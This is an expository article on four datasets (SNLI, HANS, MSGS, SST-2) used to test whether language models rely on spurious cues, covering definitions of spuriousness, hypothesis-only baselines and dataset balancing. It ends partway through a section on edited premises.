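# SNLI, HANS, MSGS and SST-2 as tests of shortcut learning in language models

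## The four tasks and the problem of shortcuts

SNLI, HANS, MSGS and SST-2 are four English datasets that researchers use to test whether a language model does a task in the intended way or follows a cue that merely tends to go with the right answer. For example, "The actor paid the judge" does not follow from "The actor was paid by the judge", because the judge paid the actor. But every word of the first sentence also occurs in the second, so a model that checks only for shared words will answer that it does follow. The same check gives the right answer when the starting sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor", so a test containing only pairs like that would never expose the shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) opened *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with these two pairs and built HANS to catch models that rely on such checks.

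The general name for the problem is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, including real use. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Position here is a spurious cue, a property of the input that goes with a label in the data but does not make the label correct. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a cue.

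HANS shares its name with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists "Clever Hans effect" as one of several older names for shortcut learning.

### Training and testing a language model

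All four datasets are for classification. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of inputs for which that label matches the dataset's.

Most of the classifiers in this literature started out as general language models. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of the same name, describes two training steps. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, for example by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, the model trains on labelled examples of one task, which adjusts all of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each task therefore ends up with its own copy of the model. If a spurious cue recurs throughout the labelled examples, fine-tuning can teach the model to use it.

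Prompting skips the second step. The user describes the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model answers without any change to its parameters. Most people now use large models this way. It also makes shortcuts harder to study, because there may be no task-specific training set where a researcher could look for the cue.

Researchers usually test a fine-tuned classifier by randomly splitting one collection of examples, training on the larger part and testing on the rest. The test data are then "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with respect to the training data, meaning that P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) = P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels. The same kinds of input therefore appear with the same labels equally often in both sets. When the two distributions differ, the test data are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.). This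 can happen because the test data come from another source or because someone has deliberately changed which inputs go with which labels.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

SNLI and HANS both concern natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it might or might not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction,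 but only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Inference in these datasets relies on everyday common sense, and formal logic alone would not yield many of the labels.

Most of the models that researchers test on HANS learned the task from MNLI, another NLI dataset. Williams, Nangia and Bowman assembled its 433,000 pairs because they found SNLI, whose premises are all image captions, too narrow (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). MNLI's premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The training set and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

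### The four datasets

Bowman and colleagues released SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in 2015 because earlier NLI datasets were too small to train neural networks. It has about 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and their wording often gives away the label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the same small model on SNLI twice, once with both sentences and once with only the hypothesis. Accuracy was 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing. The hypothesis-only result shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the model given both sentences uses it.

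SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They studied how the sentiment of a phrase builds up from its parts, especially around negation and contrast. In one of their examples, a mention of a film's "slow and repetitive parts" is followed by "but" and the phrase "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The sentence as a whole is positive, but a program that only added up the sentiment of its words could easily miss that. SST-2 is the version of the treebank that leaves out neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative. It became a standard test after Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language understanding tasks that also includes MNLI.

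What counts as a shortcut is less obvious on SST-2. As Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK*, a model that attends to words like "dull" is attending to part of the sentiment itself. Experimenters therefore often add a cue of their own, such as a meaningless marker that appears mostly in positive sentences, and test whether the model learns to use it.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set, a test set on which a model that relies on a particular shortcut is bound to fail. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 pairs from templates to target three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. All three amount to assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words or phrases. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced", even though the premise ends with those words. HANS has only two labels, entailment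 and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was unclear for many of the pairs. It is normally used only to test models that have already been trained.

MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, has its own training data. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining gives a model a preference for grammatical rules over surface ones. In one of their tasks, the model sorts sentences into two classes. Every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative ones have neither property, so either rule fits the training data perfectly. One positive example is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". The sentences are odd because a program generated them. At test time the model receives sentences such as "These reports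 that all students built that school were impressing some children", where the main verb ends in "-ing" but there is no "the", and its answer shows which rule it learned. Warstadt and colleagues summarise the answers in a linguistic bias score (LBS), which runs from −1, for a model that always follows the surface rule, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule, with 0 meaning no preference.

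SNLI and SST-2 began as ordinary tasks on which a higher score was better, and researchers later used them to study shortcuts. HANS and MSGS were diagnostics from the start. The four appeared separately between 2013 and 2020 and do not form a single official benchmark. The table shows how each is typically used in work on shortcuts. Its last column describes a model that relies only on the cue. Real models usually rely on it only in part.

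| Dataset | Training data | Test data | Cue at issue | Score of a model that uses only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI pairs, or their hypotheses alone | SNLI pairs from the same source, or their hypotheses alone | Wording of the hypothesis, such as "nobody" in contradictions | Well above the 33% of guessing; 61.6% for the classifier of Román Jaimes |
| SST-2 | Review sentences with a planted cue | Review sentences in which the cue is absent or goes with the opposite label | The word or marker that experimenters added | High while cue and label agree, about 50% without the cue, far below 50% when it is reversed |
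| HANS | Usually MNLI | HANS pairs | A hypothesis that reuses the words or phrases of the premise | Near 100% where the answer is entailment, near 0% where it is non-entailment, 50% overall |
| MSGS | MSGS sentences that fit both rules | MSGS sentences on which the rules disagree | A surface feature, such as the presence of "the" | LBS of −1 |

### Why a high score on same-source data settles little

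Suppose that one model follows the intended rule and another follows a shortcut. Their accuracies on a test set can differ by no more than the share of test examples on which the two rules give different answers. With f for the intended rule and g for the shortcut,

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X)).

If the rules rarely disagree in the training data, they will rarely disagree in a random sample held back from the same data either. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that the usual split of 80% for training and 20% for testing leaves the shortcut equally present in both parts.

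Very few MNLI examples contradict the word-matching heuristic, which predicts entailment when the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for such pairs and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled otherwise. Those 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. If the 20,000 test pairs have the same make-up, about 13 of them contradict the heuristic. Getting all 13 wrong would give a model an accuracy less than a tenth of a percentage point lower than getting them all right. Chance variation between training runs hides a gap of that size. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT three times with the same method, its accuracy on matched MNLI had a standard deviation of 0.31 points.

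In MSGS, the rules agree on every example in the ordinary training data, so no amount of additional data of that kind could distinguish between them.

Testing on another source helps reveal a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the label there. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on SNLI and HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. It scored 80% on SNLI but about 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Both datasets were new to the model, but crowdworkers had written SNLI and MNLI in much the same way, so a shortcut that works on one should work on the other. RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, had a much smaller gap, scoring 84% on SNLI and 74% on HANS.

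A lower score on a new source also doesn't prove that a model has used a shortcut. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a neural network that predates BERT, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, but only 60.7% on SNLI. ESIM may have learned rules that do not carry over, or image captions may just have been unfamiliar to it, and the overall score is consistent with either explanation. HANS provides more evidence, because the heuristics predict which examples a model will get wrong as well as how many. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, including BERT and ESIM, were almost always right on HANS examples where the correct answer was entailment, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time where it was non-entailment.

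## When a cue counts as spurious

Spurious cues are harder to identify in language than in a picture where the cue is the position of a star. In NLI data, the word "not" goes with contradiction partly because annotators overused it, but also because negating a sentence is a normal way to contradict it. Researchers often leave "spurious" undefined. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on the usual statistical meaning, a correlation without a causal link. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would fail on new data (44%) or was irrelevant to the task (36%).

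Researchers working on language have proposed three more exact definitions, which disagree about common cues. Four examples show the differences: "not" in an NLI hypothesis, "excellent" in a film review, word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis, and a stray "!!" at the end of a hypothesis.

### Words that predict the label by themselves

The strictest rule comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Any competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so the word alone should not settle the sentiment of a review. A task is a "competency problem" if every label is equally likely given any single feature:

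p(y | x<sub>i</sub>) = 1/K for every feature x<sub>i</sub> and label y,

where K is the number of labels. The right-hand side is 1/2 for SST-2 and 1/3 for SNLI.

No real dataset matches this exactly, so Gardner and colleagues test whether a word departs from it by more than chance would explain. If a word occurs in n examples and a share p of them have a certain label, then

z = (p − p<sub>0</sub>) / √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/n),

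where p<sub>0</sub> is the share to expect if the word and the label are unrelated. The denominator is the standard deviation of that share under pure chance. Suppose that a word occurs in 1,000 SNLI hypotheses, of which 500 are contradictions. Then p is 0.5, p<sub>0</sub> is 1/3, the denominator is about 0.0149 and z is about 11.2. Gardner and colleagues test all 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so they divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. That puts the threshold at a z of about 5, and the word easily passes it.

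A high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation itself may be weak. A word that occurs only 10 times, 50% of them in contradictions, has a z of 1.1. A word that occurs 100,000 times, 35% of them in contradictions, has a z of 11.2, although a model would gain very little by using it.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who draws examples from a balanced two-label task. When a certain word appears with label 0, the annotator rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Label 1 then accounts for 1/(2 − r) of the examples containing the word. If r is 0.1, that share is 52.6% however large the dataset becomes. But the z-statistic grows from 1.7 at 1,000 occurrences of the word to 5.3 at 10,000, so the bias is statistically clear only in the larger dataset.

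By this rule, "not" and "excellent" are spurious wherever they correlate with a label. "Spielberg" is also spurious. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found it in positive film reviews, although it expresses no sentiment. The formula also applies to properties other than words, including overlap, which correlates with entailment. A "!!" is spurious only in a dataset where it correlates with a label.

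The rule therefore puts cues that bear on the answer in the same class as cues that do not. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and they agree that a system for sorting film reviews should use the word "amazing". But they want to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and for that purpose they want the correlation removed.

### Cues that matter but do not suffice

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, ask what would happen to the correct label if someone changed the cue. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. For a cue x and a label y,

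- the probability of necessity is PN = P(Y<sub>without x</sub> ≠ y | x present, Y = y), the chance that an example with the cue and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the cue;
- the probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y<sub>with x</sub> = y | x absent, Y ≠ y), the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the cue.

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over the contexts in which the cue might appear. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as 1 − PS. They admit that this may be too strict, since almost any word can fail to determine the label in some context. PN is more useful in practice because it separates irrelevant cues from necessary ones.

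In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the premise says that a "differential" compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. It is not sufficient in general, because many hypotheses containing "not" do not contradict their premises. To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the cue in randomly chosen examples and then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for "!!". They used only 20 examples, so the first two figures are rough.

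PN for overlap also depends on what replaces the shared words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" and "An actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". A random replacement is rarely a synonym, so PN is high. If overlap were reduced only by substituting synonyms, PN would be near zero. Ravuru and Srivastava see overlap in this second way and call it logically independent of the inference relation. Both views are defensible, because shared words do not make a hypothesis true, but it is hard to remove them without changing what the hypothesis claims.

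As a sentiment cue, "excellent" is more like "not" than "!!", because replacing it with another adjective can easily turn a positive review into a negative one. But adding it to a negative review may leave the review negative, as in "an excellent cast, wasted on a dull script".

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the distinction matters for a model, using RoBERTa-large. They added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, trained the model only on label-balanced examples with the marker, and tested it on examples without the marker. Its accuracy hardly changed. They did the same with overlap, training on pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words and testing on pairs where it contained less than 20%. The model did poorly on the low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment. A shortcut can't explain this poor performance, because overlap did not predict the label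 in the balanced training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means the same as "entire week", and a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

In another experiment, they erased the information about a cue from the model's internal representation of each example. Erasing "!!" barely affected accuracy on the NLI task. Erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs whose correct label was not entailment, where the overlap shortcut fails. When they erased negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly. A model has to detect "not" to infer correctly, even though it can also rely on the word too much.

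Balancing the training data also affected the two kinds of cue differently. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each cue from the model's representation, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap almost unchanged (3.5 before, 3.6 after). But two debiasing methods that keep all the examples and change how much each one influences training left the "!!" score close to the original, at 42.9 and 48.5.

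### Changing only the cue

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing models: change something that should not matter and see whether the prediction moves. A sentiment model should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". They call a model f counterfactually invariant to a cue Z if

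f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the cue set to z and everything else left alone. The definition does not identify the cues that should not matter. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, applies the same idea to the correct label. Under the resulting definition, a cue is spurious if it predicts the label but changing the cue never changes the label. He compares this definition with Gardner and colleagues' rule in a toy language whose sentences all resemble "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so both definitions count "pizza" as spurious.

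Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Half of the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". No single word predicts the label, so the data fully meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet changing either word reverses the sentiment, so a word can matter to the answer even when it is uninformative by itself. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on cues like "pizza", which can predict the label without affecting the sentiment.

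Eisenstein's definition counts neither "not" nor "excellent" as spurious, because changing either word can change the correct label. Many researchers feel that a correlation between "not" and the label is more suspect, because the word carries no sentiment of its own. Eisenstein points out that neither his definition nor Gardner and colleagues' rule supports treating the two words differently, and that anyone who wants to single out negation needs a further argument.

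| Cue | Does it predict the label by itself? | Necessity and sufficiency | Can changing it change the correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in a hypothesis | Yes, contradiction | Often necessary (PN about 0.8), not sufficient | Yes |
| "excellent" in a film review | Yes, positive | Often necessary, not always sufficient | Yes |
| Word overlap | Yes, entailment | Often necessary (PN about 0.7), not sufficient | Yes, unless synonyms replace the shared words |
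| A stray "!!" | Only if the data tie it to a label | Neither | No |

Veitch and colleagues nevertheless chose negation as the cue for an experiment on MNLI. Complete invariance to negation would be a fault, since the model would have to give the same answer for "will grow" and "will not grow". Their training method demands less than that. Invariance concerns texts that nobody wrote, so no one can check it fully on existing data, and they worked out weaker conditions that an invariant model must meet. The condition depends on how the data arose. MNLI's annotators wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, and in that case the condition is that, among examples with the same correct label, the model's predictions do not depend on the cue:

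f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

A perfect classifier satisfies this condition even if it makes full use of "not", because the correct label alone determines its prediction. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating the condition. Accuracy improved greatly on the combination of label and negation where it was worst, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. They also tried a penalty that pushed the distribution of predictions to be the same with and without negation across all labels together, but it brought no improvement over ordinary training. It would penalise even a perfect classifier, because MNLI hypotheses with negation are more often contradictions.

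### How far balancing can go

Gardner and colleagues' rule suggests adding or removing examples until no word predicts a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this removes either too little or too much. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and having learned that "very good" is positive, it will label "not very good" positive too.

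Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but in such a small dataset the pair alone determines the label, so there would be nothing left to learn. The same happens in any dataset if every combination of up to n words is balanced, where n is the number of words in the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

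Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a point would be worth finding. Readers constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model without them would understand less. But defaults can also mislead a model, as their own example shows. They gave a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing a prediction back to particular words all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential. They acknowledge that one sentence does not establish how common the problem is. They would rather let a model decline to answer than have it unlearn that "great" is usually praise.

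Considering training and testing separately resolves part of this dispute, because balancing a test set doesn't remove the defaults a model has already learned elsewhere. The argument about word pairs still applies, since a model may be able to use a shortcut based on pairs even when the test balances individual words.

For training data, Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that partial balancing can help models generalise. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, for a chosen list of features that included single words, word pairs, hypothesis length and overlap. They generated new sentence pairs with a language model and used z to reject pairs in which a feature appeared with the label it was already correlated with. Filtering both SNLI and the new pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8%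 on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but lowered it from 90.5% to 88.1% on the full SNLI test set. Keeping SNLI intact and adding filtered pairs gave a smaller gain on SNLI-hard, to 81.8%, without reducing accuracy on the full set, which was 90.7%.

Small edits to existing examples can also balance data, but Gardner and colleagues calculate that this works only if the label changes about half the time for each word involved. They found that in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the median rate was 43%, and almost all the detectable word correlations were gone after editing. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the correlations were as widespread as before.

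All these methods require someone to choose what to balance. Wu and colleagues' list includes every individual word, so it includes "not", which Joshi and colleagues consider necessary. Du and colleagues add that refining a dataset removes only the biases that people have already recognised. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. For example, the sentiment of a review should not change with the names of the actors, even if some actors tend to appear in better films.

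### From a correlation in the data to a model's use of it

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model trained on it never uses. Counting how often words occur with each label is enough to show that the correlation exists, but showing that the model uses it requires examining the model's behaviour.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that in MNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a classifier had labelled correctly without the premise and rewrote the premise to make a different label correct. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences could follow the new premise, even though the hypothesis still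 pointed to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and reports that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

Gardner and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses these correlations. They gave ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, single-word inputs with the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the correlations. But these inputs are unlike real sentence pairs, and Gardner and colleagues caution that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

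Changing realistic examples gives better evidence, and the right change depends on the kind of cue. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. An invariance test suits "!!" because if deleting the marker changes the prediction, the model was using it. Deleting "not" or "excellent" proves much less, since the prediction often should change. For those words, a tester has to keep the cue, change the rest of the example so that another label becomes correct, and check whether the model predicts the new label.

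HANS applies this approach to overlap, using sentence pairs that all have high word overlap but don't all have the same label. But changing the rest of an example brings in new material, such as a passive construction, which the model may misunderstand for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of high-overlap pairs whose correct label was not entailment. It got 93.6% of the MNLI pairs right, but only 56.2% of the HANS pairs. Overlap was high in both sets, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

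## SNLI and labels that can be guessed from the hypothesis

Most of SNLI's known spurious cues arose when crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. These cues let a classifier label about two thirds of the test set correctly without the premise. That result doesn't show whether models that receive both sentences use the same cues, which researchers didn't test directly until several years later.

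### How Bowman and colleagues made SNLI

Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, a worker was shown a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions. One had to be definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. This kept the three labels almost equally common. Nearly all the premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 images.

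Photo captions helped settle whether two sentences describe the same event, which had been a problem in earlier NLI datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences report the same event. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions are between broad general claims. If they always assume one, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about the appointment of a Supreme Court judge. In SNLI both sentences are about one photo, so annotators can assume that a dog mentioned in both is the same dog.

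The dataset has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part. Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses average 8.3.

In a validation round, four other workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, including all the development and test pairs. With the author's label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the "gold" label. All five votes agreed for 58.3% of the pairs, and only 2% had no majority. The gold label matched the author's in 91.2% of cases. Workers agreed least about the neutral label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

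This round checked whether the labels were correct, so it could not show whether they were predictable from the hypothesis alone. The label for a hypothesis like "Nobody is outside" can be correct and still be easy to guess without the premise.

### Cues left by the writing task

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers developed quick ways to write hypotheses for each label. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one says that she is "not taking money" for them.

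| Label | Common recipe | Typical words in SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one, such as "dog" with "animal" | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, least |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Deny something, or describe an activity that rules out the one in the caption | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

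"Sleeping" often signals a contradiction because a sleeping person cannot be doing most of the things people do in photos. "Cat" does too, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

The instructions themselves may have suggested some of these recipes. Their example of an entailment turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors", and their example of a neutral hypothesis added the purpose "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information,

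PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ],

which is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. They added 100 to each count so that very rare words would not top the list.

Each word covers few examples. "Nobody" occurs in 0.1% of the contradictions and "sleeping" in 3.2%, so a classifier needs many such cues to do well. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found 3,496 features in the training set that correlate with a label at a z-statistic above 2. Some would pass this loose threshold by chance, but the strongest are far above it. "For" and "to" correlate with neutral at z-statistics of 94 and 83, which fits the habit of adding a purpose, and "sleeping" correlates with contradiction at 81. Combinations of words can predict the label even better. Román Jaimes found that 93% of the hypotheses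 with "a human" are entailments, but practically all of those with "tall human" are neutral.

Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect this word overlap, unlike the other cues. The strongest correlation Ross and colleagues found was between heavy word overlap and entailment, with a z of 140.

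### Classifiers without the premise

To measure how well the cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, to predict it from the hypothesis alone. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its accuracy on the SNLI test set was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

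Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently did the same with a neural network. They took InferSent, a competitive NLI model of the time that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and removed the part that handles the premise. This version scored 69.0% on SNLI. Newer classifiers have not done much better. Srikanth and Rudinger got 70% from a RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone, so most of the information about the label in the hypothesis seems to lie in simple features that fastText can already use.

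*Reading Why* (2026) reports that a logistic regression on word counts gained little from the premise. It scored 64.8% with the hypothesis alone and at most 65.7% with both sentences. Such a model adds up evidence from each word separately, so it cannot compare words in the premise with words in the hypothesis.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, including MPE (Multiple Premise Entailment), which, like SNLI, uses Flickr30k captions. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, and workers only judged the labels. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 42.4% on MPE, the same as always guessing the most common label. This supports the view that SNLI's cues come from workers writing the hypotheses rather than from the captions. But MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, so the classifier also had much less training data than it did for SNLI.

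A classifier can also succeed without the premise by learning facts about the world. In another of the ten datasets, the classifier correctly accepted hypotheses stating that experts were sentient and rejected one stating that a campaign was. It may have learned which kinds of things are sentient. Poliak and colleagues do not count this as an error of understanding, but they consider such examples uninteresting as tests of inference.

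### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into an easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard subset, often called SNLI-hard, which contained the remaining third. They trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the ordinary training set, using both premise and hypothesis, and scored them on each subset.

| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
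|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

All three models were more than 20 points less accurate on the hard items than on the easy ones. The hard items make up a third of the test set but about two thirds of DIIN's errors. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts in the hypothesis.

The same figures also limit that conclusion. A model that reproduced fastText's answers would get all of the easy items right and none of the hard ones. The models scored around 70% on the hard items, so they were using the premise much of the time. A gap would also appear without any shortcut if the hard items were harder for other reasons, such as including more borderline cases.

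The hard subset also contains cues. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes evidence against contradiction. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) drew 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses from SNLI. A baseline that ranks hypotheses only by the word sequences they share with the premise was more accurate on the hard hypotheses than on the easy ones. A model could therefore improve its score on the hard subset by switching from one shortcut to another.

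### Do models with both sentences use the cues?

A hypothesis-only classifier and a full model train on different inputs, so the classifier's success does not show how the full model works. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person a task from examples that contain giveaways. A student who can't see the context has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn the task properly.

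Testing a full model on hypotheses without premises does not show whether it relies on the cues either, because it was not trained on such inputs. Ignatev and colleagues gave a RoBERTa model uninformative premises, and it scored below chance on the hard hypotheses. So the model had learned the cues and used them when the premise was uninformative, but it might still ignore them when the premise is informative.

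Srikanth and Rudinger obtained better evidence by rewriting the premises of examples that simpler classifiers had got right, so that a different label became correct. They edited 300 SNLI examples by hand, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which is set in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the premise now entails the hypothesis.

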